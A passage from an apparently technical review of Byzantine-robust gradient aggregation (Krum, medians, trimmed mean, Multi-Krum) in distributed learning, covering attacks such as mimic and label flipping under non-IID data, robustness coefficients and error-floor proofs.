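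On other hospital data, centred clipping, a different type of robust rule, came closer to matching averaging. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant* (2026), trained a network to detect heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. With no attack, centred clipping had an F1 score of 0.77 for atrial fibrillation, compared with 0.81 for averaging with the Adam optimizer. They did not test Krum or the median, but they too note that robust rules can fail without an attack when classes are imbalanced.

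All of these models are small by current standards, with at most about 22 million parameters, and the coordinate median's results come only from much smaller networks. A median over language-model gradients could lose as little as it did on PathMNIST or as much as it did on MNIST, depending on how much the text differs between workers. Experiments that split image data by class are a poor guide to that difference.

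## Attacks on Krum and the median under non-IID data

Krum and the median lose accuracy on non-IID data even when every worker is honest. Attackers can increase the loss, because when workers' data differ, a malicious vector can pass as an honest one and an honest worker with unusual data can look malicious.

### Why heterogeneity helps the attacker

When all workers sample from the same distribution, attackers can hide only within the sampling noise, which larger batches or momentum reduce. Non-IID data add differences between honest workers' gradients that neither method reduces.

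The digit example shows how much room this spread gives an attacker. Ten honest workers each hold a different digit, and there are three Byzantine workers, so n = 13 and Krum scores each gradient by its distances to its eight nearest neighbours. At the start of training, the honest bias gradients average zero. Each lies at a squared distance of 0.9 from that average and 2 from every other honest gradient.

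Suppose all three attackers send the same vector u, of length r. The eight nearest neighbours of u are the two other copies, at distance zero, and its six nearest honest vectors, so its score is at most 6(0.9 + r²). At least five of an honest vector's eight nearest neighbours are also honest, so its score is at least 10. Krum therefore returns u whenever r is below about 0.87, whatever its direction. An honest gradient has a length of 0.95, so the attackers can move the server in any direction with a step almost as long as an honest one. If the workers had mixed digits and sent the momentum of 32-image gradients, the same calculation with expected distances would limit r to about 0.03.

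Even a crude attack can fit inside this spread. If a worker with threes reverses its gradient, the result is closer to the gradients of honest workers with other digits (squared distance 1.6) than those gradients are to each other (squared distance 2).

Krum can also select an attacker with more typical data over an honest worker with a single digit. Karimireddy and colleagues tested Krum on MNIST sorted by label, with 20 workers, at most three of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers trained on images from the whole dataset with false labels, turning each digit y into 9 − y, and Krum selected them almost every time. This is probably because a batch of all ten digits with flipped labels still contains all ten labels, so its bias gradient is close to zero, which is also the honest average. That gradient is closer to each honest worker's bias gradient than those are to each other, even though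 the attacker's gradient for the pixel weights trains the model to predict the wrong digits.

### The mimic attack

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker's gradient in every round. An honest worker computed each vector the server receives, so no test of a single vector can expose the attack. The server could look for exact duplicates, but the attackers could add a little noise to avoid detection.

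The attackers can copy any honest worker, but copying some does more damage. For about one pass through the data, they estimate the direction in which the honest gradients vary most. They then copy the worker whose gradients, summed over this period, extend furthest along that direction. Because they keep copying the same worker, the error points in a similar direction each round and does not cancel out.

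Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate the effect with honest vectors whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random, so the true mean is zero. Suppose there are 20 honest workers and 5 attackers who all copy one of them. In each coordinate, the copied value has six of the 25 votes, so the median equals it when at least seven of the other 19 workers agree, which happens about 92% of the time. If all 25 workers were honest, the median would match a given worker's value about 58% of the time. Every entry of Krum's output and of the median is +1 or −1, so both have a squared error of 1 per coordinate, compared with about 0.09 for the plain average.

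They then tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, using their label-sorted split, so each of the 20 honest workers had examples of essentially one digit. The classes were balanced, and each worker used batches of 32 and no momentum. Training lasted 600 rounds. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last 150 rounds and three runs.

| Rule | Identical data | Non-IID data |
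|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

With IID data, the attack did little harm because the copied gradient resembled the others. With non-IID data, a network trained with Krum was about as accurate as one that recognises three or four of the ten digits.

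The bias gradients again explain much of Krum's result. Krum counts 18 neighbours here, and each digit belongs to two honest workers. The copied worker has six neighbours at distance zero (its five copies and the other honest worker with the same digit), and the remaining 12 each add 2, so its score is 24. A worker with any other digit has only one neighbour at distance zero, so its score is 17 · 2 = 34. Krum therefore keeps returning the copied digit, at least until the pixel weights change the distances.

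The median's loss is harder to attribute to the copying. In the bias for the copied digit, the attack raises the number of workers that send −0.9 from two to seven out of 25, but the median is +0.1 with or without the attack. Sorted data alone can therefore account for part of the loss, and the table does not separate this part from the effect of the attack.

### Why plain averaging did better

Under this attack, plain averaging beat every robust rule in the table. Copying one worker five times changes only the weights in the average. It raises the target's weight from 5% to 24% and lowers each other honest worker's to 4%. The server still minimises a weighted sum of honest losses, in which the target's digit counts for 28% and each of the others for 8%. A network can learn all ten digits from this mixture, whereas Krum ignores most of them.

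This comparison favours averaging because the attackers send only honest vectors. Averaging is still unsafe, since a single worker that sends an arbitrary vector can control the average completely. The result shows only that a robust rule can do more harm than the attack itself.

### Five attacks on the unrepaired rules

Allouah and colleagues compared the rules under a wider range of attacks. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1. The workers used batches of 25 and momentum with β = 0.9. The attacks were Baruch and colleagues' small shift, inner-product manipulation, flipped labels, reversed gradients and mimic. They optimised the strength of the first two.

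The table shows the model's highest test accuracy, in per cent, during 800 steps, averaged over five runs. Averaging without attackers reached 98.03%, and random guessing would score about 10%.

| Rule | Small shift | Inner product | Flipped labels | Reversed gradients | Mimic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 10.28 | 12.76 | 51.17 | 86.78 | 10.19 |
| Coordinate median | 68.74 | 19.48 | 33.34 | 27.96 | 64.01 | 19.48 |
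| Trimmed mean | 76.16 | 69.96 | 36.87 | 27.45 | 89.83 | 27.45 |
| Geometric median | 92.01 | 65.61 | 93.94 | 57.86 | 96.85 | 57.86 |

Krum learned almost nothing under three of the five attacks. The most damaging attack differed from rule to rule, so testing only one or two attacks can make a rule look much safer than it is. Allouah and colleagues therefore argue for judging each rule by its worst case. Even that figure is optimistic, because a new attack could do more damage than the five known ones tested. Some averages are also uncertain. For example, the trimmed mean's accuracy under flipped labels had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across runs.

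The table has no results for plain averaging under attack, but the effect of reversed gradients can be calculated. If all four attackers send the reverse of the honest average, the plain average is (13 − 4)/17, or about 53%, of the honest average. It still points the right way, so training would only slow down. If the attackers make their vectors more than 3.25 times as long, the plain average points the wrong way.

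Krum's 86.78% under mimic seems to contradict the 37.33% in Karimireddy and colleagues' study, but the two set-ups differ in several ways that help Krum:

- **The split.** With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, many workers have several digits, so a copied worker can teach the network more than one.
- **The score.** Allouah and colleagues report the highest accuracy at any step, while Karimireddy and colleagues average the last 150 rounds. If accuracy rises and falls as Krum switches between workers, a maximum hides the falls.
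- **The training.** Allouah and colleagues used momentum and a much larger step size (0.75 at the start, compared with 0.01), and their baseline was about five points higher.

Karimireddy and colleagues also ran their attacks with momentum, and Allouah and colleagues also used milder splits. The gap between 37.33% and 86.78% combines all these differences. The median scored about 64% in both studies, so the differences did not help every rule.

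### Newer tests

Later work suggests that the noise-based attacks are stronger on non-IID data than their original form implies. Baruch and colleagues' formula for the size of the shift assumes normally distributed honest values, and for 5 attackers among 25 workers it gives only 0.25 standard deviations. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) adjusts the small shift and inner-product manipulation to the larger variance of non-IID gradients, and the adjusted attacks often do more damage than min-max and min-sum. According to *Exploit Gradient Skewness* (2025), min-max and min-sum push a malicious vector as far as possible from an honest reference gradient while keeping it within the honest variance. The adjusted attacks are also simpler to carry out, because min-max and min-sum have to solve an optimisation problem to find that vector.

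Tripathi and colleagues tested Krum and the median as baselines for their defence, which runs Krum on a low-dimensional projection of the updates. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 workers with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. In the results below, the server sampled ten workers per round, two of them attackers. The accuracies are averages over all rounds, including the early ones, so they are lower than the final accuracies.

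| Rule | No attack | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Coordinate median | 48.0% | 35.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 39.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 47.5% |

Krum's accuracy hardly changed under attack because it was already very low without one, so this is not evidence that Krum is robust. Multi-Krum was almost twice as accurate, presumably because it keeps several updates instead of one.

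The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did worst under an attack that Tripathi and colleagues designed against defences like their own. The attackers estimate the directions in which past updates varied and keep most of their vector within those directions, so the attack also works against simpler rules. The study has no results for plain averaging, so it cannot show whether any of these rules was worth using.

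### Misjudging the number of attackers

These experiments usually give the server the number of attackers, f, but in practice f is unknown. Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate, f̂. The coordinate median does not, but it discards as many values as a trimmed mean that assumes the largest possible number of attackers.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. Each worker trained for 49 or 98 local steps before the server combined the results with the trimmed mean. They varied f̂ from 0 to 7, with either no attackers or four that sent random noise. The trimmed mean is the plain average at f̂ = 0 and the coordinate median at f̂ = 7, where trimming seven values at each end leaves only the two middle ones to average.

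| Values trimmed at each end, f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 (coordinate median) | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating f by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, because up to one forged value per coordinate survived the trimming. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 2 points when the workers' data were similar and by 11 when they were very different. If f is uncertain, the server should therefore use a high estimate, though this loses more accuracy on non-IID data. Without attackers, the median was 22 points less accurate than averaging at α = 0.1 but only 2 points less at α = 10.

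With α = 0.1 and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none. A likely reason is that the forged values were extreme and filled half of the eight trimmed places, so the server discarded fewer honest values.

A small example shows why overestimating f causes error under every rule. Suppose 12 workers send 0, 4 send 1, and the server sets f = 4. The four workers that sent 1 could all be Byzantine, in which case the honest workers agree exactly and the correct answer is 0, so the rule has to return 0. If all 16 workers are in fact honest, the correct average is 0.25, and the rule's squared error is one third of the variance of the honest values.

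Chen, Zhang and Huang generalise this to any f up to f̂. For a rule that tolerates f̂ attackers, the ratio of squared error to honest variance is in the worst case at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With 16 workers and no attackers, this ratio rises from 0.33 for f̂ = 4 to 0.78 for f̂ = 7. The variant of Krum that leaves out f̂ vectors has a proven upper bound of 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂), which is 8 for f̂ = 4 and about 10.7 for f̂ = 7. Krum's bound is large even for small f̂, so overestimating f changes it by less than a factor of two.

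Underestimating f can break Krum completely. If the estimate is f̂, the decoy attack that Krum was designed to resist works again with f̂ + 3 attackers. When Krum scores a vector, it ignores only the f̂ + 1 others farthest from it, so if f̂ + 2 attackers send the same distant decoy, every honest vector's score includes at least one copy. The last attacker can then get the lowest score by sending a vector slightly closer to the decoys than the honest vectors are.

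### When attackers can only change labels

The Byzantine model lets attackers send any update, but some attackers can only tamper with their training data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' email. A hacker who marks spam as legitimate changes the labels, but the software still computes the gradients correctly from those labels.

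Such an attacker has limited influence on an average. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's full gradient and the honest average. The plain average of all full gradients is 1 − δ times the honest average plus δ times the poisoned average, so it differs from the honest average by at most δA. The error of a robust rule depends on ξ, the largest distance between an honest worker's full gradient and the honest average. If A and ξ are about equal, averaging can be at least as accurate as a robust rule.

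This happens when each worker has examples of only one digit. If an attacker with threes labels them as sixes, it sends the same bias gradient as an honest worker with sixes, and A and ξ are then both 0.95. With ten honest workers and one such attacker, the average is off by about 0.09, the median by 0.32 and Krum by 0.95.

Peng and colleagues prove that averaging has the smallest possible error, up to a constant factor, when the data differ this much between workers. With averaging, the final squared gradient norm is proportional to δ²ξ². Their bound for the trimmed mean is proportional to δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², which grows without limit as δ approaches one half. They did not analyse or test Krum or the median.

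In the experiments, ten workers trained a small network on MNIST, and one of them flipped some or all of its labels. The table compares averaging, the trimmed mean and LFighter, a defence against label flipping that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Average | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
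| 5 | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% |

Averaging beat the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations of split and flipping rate that Peng and colleagues tried, though by very little when the data were similar. However, LFighter was 11 points more accurate than averaging at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 with all labels flipped, and averaging beat every defence at every flipping rate only at a parameter of 0.01. They recommend averaging when the data differ strongly between workers, or when the poisoned gradients are no further from the honest average than honest gradients are.

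This recommendation depends on the limit on A. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain robust rules are optimal against data poisoning when the disturbance has no limit. An attacker who can alter the images as well as the labels, a faulty chip, or a participant who runs modified software may come closer to that case.

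The choice between averaging and a robust rule therefore depends on what a bad worker can send and on how much the workers' data differ. If workers can send arbitrary vectors, averaging is not an option. The trimmed mean at least kept Chen, Zhang and Huang's model at 55% accuracy at α = 0.1, where averaging fell to chance. If the workers' data are similar, a robust rule lowers accuracy by only a few points, a small loss for protection against faults. But if the data differ strongly and the server can trust the workers' software, the trimmed mean and the median can lower accuracy more than a few workers with false labels would.

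## Error bounds for Krum and the median when heterogeneity is bounded

The original guarantees for Krum and the coordinate median do not apply to non-IID data, but a weaker guarantee holds if the honest workers' full gradients do not differ too much. Papers usually assume that the heterogeneity stays below a fixed number G² at every parameter value x. Training with either rule then reaches points where the norm of the honest gradient ∇L_H is at most a constant times G. The constant depends on the rule, n and f.

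### A criterion without distributions

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · V_S

Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, V_S is their variance (the mean squared distance to that average), and κ is the robustness coefficient. The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which n − f workers are honest.

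Blanchard and colleagues' (α, f)-resilience concerns the average output over random mini-batches and assumes that all honest vectors come from one distribution. The new criterion concerns a single output for a single set of vectors, whatever their source, and does not involve the length of the gradient. Its error bound scales with the actual spread of the honest vectors, so if they are all equal, the rule must return their common value.

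The error bound √κ · G implies a condition similar to the old variance-to-norm condition. The output has a positive component along ∇L_H whenever ‖∇L_H‖ is greater than √κ · G. For Krum with n = 17 and f = 4, this allows a spread of up to 34% of the gradient's length, compared with 10% under Blanchard and colleagues' Proposition 1. With a larger spread the output may point the wrong way, but its error is still at most √κ · G.

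### Why Krum satisfies it

The proof uses the variant of Krum that leaves out the f furthest vectors, so each vector's score covers the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself. Let K be the vector that Krum returns, and let V be the variance of the set S.

1. K has the lowest score, so its score is at most the average score of the members of S. The score of a member of S is at most the sum of its squared distances to all n − f members of S, because Krum counts the nearest n − f vectors. This sum averages 2(n − f)V over the members of S, so K's score is at most 2(n − f)V.
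2. K's nearest vectors and the set S each contain n − f of the n vectors, so they have at least n − 2f vectors in common.
3. For each common vector xᵢ, ‖K − x̄_S‖² ≤ 2‖K − xᵢ‖² + 2‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖². Over all common vectors, the first terms add up to at most twice K's score, or 4(n − f)V, and the second terms to at most 2(n − f)V.

Together these give (n − 2f) · ‖K − x̄_S‖² ≤ 6(n − f)V, so Krum is (f, κ)-robust with

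κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) = 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

The attackers affect only step 2, where they reduce the overlap. The argument holds for every f below n/2, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues' earlier proof for Krum required n > 4f.

### Coefficients for the other rules

Allouah and colleagues use the fact that the total distance from the geometric median to the n vectors is no larger than the total distance from x̄_S to them. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the geometric median and x̄_S is then at most 2/(n − 2f) times the sum of the distances from the vectors in S to x̄_S. Squaring this gives κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))². In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the same κ holds for each coordinate of the coordinate median, and therefore for the whole vector.

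The proof for the trimmed mean compares, in each coordinate, the n − 2f values that the rule averages with the values in S. The averaged values include at most f from outside S and leave out at most 2f from S. Each outside value lies between two trimmed values from S, so it cannot be further from the average of S than the more distant of the two. Only these values, at most 3f in total, contribute to the error, so the coefficient is proportional to f.

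The table gives the proven coefficients for 17 workers, with r = f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | κ | f = 0 | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 54 |
| Coordinate and geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 324 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0 | 0.43 | 3.9 | 432 |
| Smallest possible | r | 0 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 8 |

The last row is Chen, Zhang and Huang's limit for a server that estimates f correctly. Of the rules listed, only the trimmed mean has a coefficient that goes to zero as the Byzantine fraction does. Nearest neighbour mixing, which averages each vector with its neighbours before the server applies a rule, also gives Krum and the medians this property.

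These are upper bounds, and some are far from exact. With f = 8, the trimmed mean discards eight values at each end and returns the median, yet the table gives a bound of 432 for the trimmed mean and 324 for the median.

The coefficients are also a poor guide to which rule works best. They rank the trimmed mean first and the two medians equal, but in Allouah and colleagues' five-attack test, with the same 17 workers and 4 attackers, the geometric median had a much better worst-case result than the trimmed mean or the coordinate median. A coefficient accounts for the worst possible inputs, which the five attacks may not produce.

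### The floor under the gradient norm

To turn an error bound for one round into a bound for a whole run, Allouah and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth: the gradient changes by at most c times the distance that x moves. Each worker computes its full gradient and the step size is 1/c. If R is the rule's output at x, smoothness implies

‖∇L_H(x)‖² ≤ ‖R − ∇L_H(x)‖² + 2c · (L_H(x) − L_H(x_new))

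The first term on the right is at most κG². When the inequality is averaged over T rounds, the loss differences cancel except for the total drop in the loss, which is at most D, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. The average squared gradient norm over the run is therefore at most

κG² + 2cD/T

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) state the result in this form in *Robust Distributed Learning*. Only the second term goes to zero as training continues. For 17 workers and 4 attackers, √κ · G is about 2.9G for Krum, compared with 0.67G for a rule with the smallest possible κ.

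The theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* concerns a single model. The server cannot see ∇L_H, so it returns the model at which the rule's output was shortest. The theorem bounds the squared gradient norm there by

4κG² + 4cD/T

which after many rounds gives 5.9G for Krum and 1.3G for the smallest possible coefficient. However, the last step of the proof treats the gradient at the returned model as equal to the rule's output there, and the two can differ by √κ · G. Allowing for this difference raises the factor from 4 to 9, and the two figures to 8.8G and 2G. The average over rounds does not have this problem, so a server that returns the model from a random round keeps the smaller bound in expectation.

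Even 2.9G is a weak guarantee. Where the honest gradient has length 2.9G, G² is only about 10% of the workers' mean squared gradient length, so the honest workers still nearly agree. The guarantee therefore covers only the part of training before their disagreements matter. In the digit example with one digit per worker, the honest bias gradients average to zero from the start, so the guarantee covers none of the training for the biases.

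*Robust Distributed Learning* adds that a G² valid at every x can be extremely large in practice. The proof needs the bound only at the points the run visits, so a smaller G² is enough if heterogeneity is lower there.

A small example gives a lower bound on the worst-case error floor of Krum and the coordinate median. Suppose 17 workers train one number x, and worker i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)². Eight honest workers have aᵢ = 1, five honest workers have aᵢ = 0, and four attackers copy the second group. Both rules return x, the gradient of the group at 0, in every round. Training ends at x = 0, where the honest gradient is −8/13, or about −0.62. G is about 0.49, so the honest gradient has a norm of about 1.26G. The worst-case floor for these two rules with 17 workers and 4 attackers is therefore between 1.26G and 2.9G.

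Krum also has an error floor when there are no attackers. Its proven coefficient κ is 6 at f = 0, which gives a bound of 2.4G, but the true coefficient is smaller. With f = 0, this variant of Krum sums the squared distances to all the vectors, so it returns the one nearest their average. That vector's squared distance from the average cannot exceed the variance, so κ is at most 1.

The digit example reaches this limit. As Krum drives the classifier towards certainty that every image is a 0, the length of the honest bias gradient approaches 0.95, which is exactly G. For the coordinate median, the 4 in the table can likewise be replaced with 1, because the median and mean differ by at most one standard deviation. The trimmed mean is the only rule in the table whose floor disappears completely at f = 0, where it equals the plain average.

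### Mini-batch gradients

For mini-batch gradients, Allouah and colleagues analyse training in which the workers send momentum and the server returns the model from a random round. The expected squared gradient norm is then at most

36κG² + 102σ · √( cD · (6κ + 1/(n − f)) / T )

plus terms that shrink like 1/T or faster. As T grows, the theorem prescribes smaller steps and a momentum weight closer to 1, so sampling noise affects only the terms that vanish. The factor of 36 comes from the proof and raises Krum's floor to about 18G for 17 workers and 4 attackers.

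When workers have identical data, G is zero and the whole bound goes to zero as T grows. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) had already proved convergence in this case for any f below n/2. The proof assumes only smoothness and noise of bounded variance, so Krum no longer needs a variance-to-norm condition when workers send momentum.

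In the noise term, 1/(n − f) reflects the usual benefit of averaging over honest workers, and the robust rule adds 6κ. For Krum with 17 workers, 4 of them attackers, 6κ is 52 and 1/(n − f) is 0.08. The number of rounds the bound requires to reach a given accuracy is proportional to their sum. Adding workers at a fixed Byzantine fraction leaves κ unchanged, so the bound hardly improves.

This is too pessimistic for the median, because a criterion that must hold for any vectors cannot account for the independence of the honest workers' errors. The median of n independent normal values has an error that shrinks like 1/√n, and Yin and colleagues' analysis reflects this rate.

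### Does the median's error grow with the number of parameters?

The coefficient of the coordinate median does not contain the number of parameters d. Earlier analyses did have such a factor. Farhadkhani and colleagues measured the spread of the honest vectors by the largest distance between any two of them, and bounded the median's error by that distance times

n/(2(n − f)) · min{2√(n − f), √d}

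With n = 17, f = 4 and a large model, this factor is 4.7. Allouah and colleagues' coefficient gives a factor of 2.0 for the same measure of spread. The factors differ because the two most distant workers can change from one coordinate to the next, so the largest distances in the separate coordinates do not add up to the largest distance between whole vectors. Squared errors and variances do add up across coordinates, so a ratio that holds in every coordinate also holds for the whole vector.

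In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) assume that the largest variance in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix) is at most s². They report that the coordinate median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can then have an error of at least order s√(δd), while the smallest achievable error due to the attackers is of order s√δ.

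The two statements agree once both use the same measure of variance. If the honest vectors vary equally in all directions, their total variance is d times the variance in one direction, so the total already includes the dimension factor. With a million parameters, 100 workers, ten of them attackers, and a standard deviation of s in each coordinate, the attackers can shift the median by about 0.14s in every coordinate. The whole vector then shifts by about 140s, which is 0.14 times the total standard deviation of 1,000s and 140 times the standard deviation in any one direction.

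Whether a better rule would help depends on the number of workers. In this example, sampling noise alone puts the average of the 90 honest vectors about 105s from the true mean. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for any method contains a matching term of order s√(d/n). When there are far more parameters than workers, this term dominates, and the proven gap between the three rules and the best possible one falls from a factor of √d to about √f, ignoring constants.

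For heterogeneity, the target is the average of the honest gradients, so this sampling term does not appear. The n − f honest gradients can vary around their average in at most n − f − 1 directions, so G² is at most n − f − 1 times the largest variance in any one direction, however many parameters the model has.

Filtering, which repeatedly removes or down-weights vectors that lie far out along the direction of greatest variance, avoids the √d factor. In the form that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the server's computation grows like δn²d³, compared with nd for the median. With a million parameters, d³ alone is 10¹⁸. They note that faster versions can reduce the computation to about nd.

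### Multi-Krum and the smallest valid coefficient

Multi-Krum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, had no proof of robustness until Bareilles and colleagues published one in 2026. A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also robust for every larger κ, so they define a unique coefficient κ* as the largest ratio of squared error to variance that any input can produce. The ratio for any particular input is therefore a lower bound on κ*, and any κ for which the rule is proved robust is an upper bound.

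For Krum, they choose better weights in step 3 of the proof, which lowers the factor 6 to (1 + √2)², or about 5.83. Their lower bound for odd n is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). The example with eight, five and four workers attains this bound, where it equals 1.6.

Their upper bound for Multi-Krum equals Krum's while m is small and then falls as m grows. When attackers are rare, the fall begins once m exceeds about 17% of n. With 17 workers and 4 attackers it begins at m = 9. The bound is lowest at m = n − f, where it equals

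(n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²

For n > 3f, they also show by example that Multi-Krum's coefficient is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when m = n − f. Suppose f workers send −1, n − 2f send 0, and f send a value just below 1. The workers that sent −1 have the highest scores, so Multi-Krum discards them and returns about f/(n − f). If the discarded workers were honest and those near 1 were Byzantine, the correct average would be −f/(n − f), and the error would be about twice the size of that average.

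The upper bound is loose when attackers are few. At f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average and κ* is 0, but the formula gives 1. The counting step from the trimmed-mean proof removes this gap. The n − f vectors that Multi-Krum selects differ from the honest set by at most f vectors on each side, and only those vectors contribute to the error. Combining this with Bareilles and colleagues' limits on the selected vectors' scores gives

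κ* ≤ 2f/(n − f) · [ 1 + (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√2 + √(f/(n − f)))² ]

This bound goes to zero as f/n does, so Multi-Krum with m = n − f has a coefficient of the best possible order. The table compares the bounds.

| Workers n, attackers f | Krum, range for κ* | Multi-Krum, lower bound | Multi-Krum, 2026 upper bound | Multi-Krum, counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 4 | 1.6 to 8.4 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
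| 100, 10 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 100, 1 | 0.98 to 5.9 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.07 |

With 100 workers and 10 attackers, Multi-Krum's largest possible coefficient is below Krum's smallest possible one, so its worst case is provably better. With 17 workers and 4 attackers, the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not show which rule has the better worst case.

Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians. The example with eight, five and four workers also applies to the medians, so κ* for both medians is between 1.6 and 8.3 with 17 workers and 4 attackers.

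## Limits that apply to every aggregation rule

With 17 workers and 4 attackers, Krum's proof allows an error floor of 2.9G, and a better rule would lower it. No algorithm that learns only from the workers' messages can remove the floor completely, however much it computes, because the server does not know which workers are honest.

### An honest outlier looks like an attacker

When one worker's gradients differ greatly from all the others, the server should ignore them if the worker is malicious, but use them if the worker is honest and has unusual data, because no other worker can supply that information. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server cannot tell the two cases apart. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) starts from the same observation about honest workers with outlying losses.

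A proof in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) shows that no aggregation rule can always recover the honest average when honest workers send different values. With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, suppose that eight send 0, one sends −9 and one sends 9. If the worker that sent 9 is Byzantine, the honest average is −1. If the worker that sent −9 is Byzantine, the honest average is 1. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so its output is at least 1 away from the honest average in one of the two cases. Choosing the output at random does not help, because the larger of the two expected errors is still at least 1.

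The honest variance in this example is 8, so the squared error is one eighth of the variance. This ratio equals f/(n − 2f), the smallest possible robustness coefficient κ.

Richer messages would not help either. The same proof holds even if workers report their entire data distributions, because a Byzantine worker can report any distribution that an honest worker might have. The server needs outside evidence, such as its own clean data. Ruan and colleagues mention methods that use such data to score workers, but add that the data are often unavailable.

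### From one round to a whole training run

Karimireddy and colleagues extend the argument to training with a pair of quadratic problems. In a version with 20 workers and one parameter x, sixteen workers have the loss ½x² and four have the loss ½(x − 5)². There are two possibilities:

- **All twenty workers are honest.** The average honest loss is lowest at x = 1.
- **The four unusual workers are Byzantine.** They compute gradients as if they had the loss ½(x − 5)². The average honest loss is lowest at x = 0.

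The workers send the same messages whether all of them are honest or four are Byzantine, so any algorithm ends at the same x in both cases, however many rounds it runs. The honest gradient at x is x − 1 in the first case and x in the second, and at least one of these has an absolute value of at least 0.5.

In general, the unusual workers make up a fraction δ, and their gradients are shifted by G/√δ. The honest variance is then (1 − δ)G² in the first case and zero in the second, so both satisfy the bound G². If the losses have curvature μ, the two minima are G√δ/μ apart, and in at least one case

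‖∇L_H‖² ≥ δG²/4 and L_H − min L_H ≥ δG²/(8μ)

(Karimireddy and colleagues print 4μ in the second bound, but their construction gives 8μ.)

The first case has no attackers, so an algorithm can incur this error merely because it is designed to tolerate them. Krum and the other (f, κ)-robust rules incur more than the minimum error. They must return the common gradient of the sixteen workers, so training ends at x = 0. If everyone is honest, the honest gradient there has a size of 1, and its square is four times the lower bound.

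The upper bound κG² has the same order as this lower bound when κ is proportional to δ. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar pair of problems for methods built on a robust rule. The two problems have different minima, but a robust rule can return the same output for both.

### Least squares has no uniform G

These bounds assume that a single constant G limits the heterogeneity at every x. Allouah and colleagues show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that such a constant may not exist even for least-squares regression.

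Their example has two honest workers with one data point each. The model predicts an output b from an input a as x · a, with loss ½(x · a − b)². One worker has the point a = 1, b = 0, and the other has a = 0, b = 1. Their gradients are x and 0. The average is x/2 and the variance is

x²/4

which grows without limit as x moves away from zero. There are no attackers and no sampling noise in this example.

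The variance grows because the two losses have different curvature. In the problem with twenty workers, all losses had the same curvature, so the differences between gradients were the same at every x. Here one loss curves upwards, and the other is flat because its input is zero, which makes the prediction independent of x.

A finite G does exist on any bounded region, but a proof that uses it must also show that training stays inside the region.

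### A weaker assumption and a lower breakdown point

(G, B)-dissimilarity, which researchers already used for distributed training without attackers, lets the variance grow with the gradient of the average loss:

(1/(n − f)) · sum of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L_H‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H‖²

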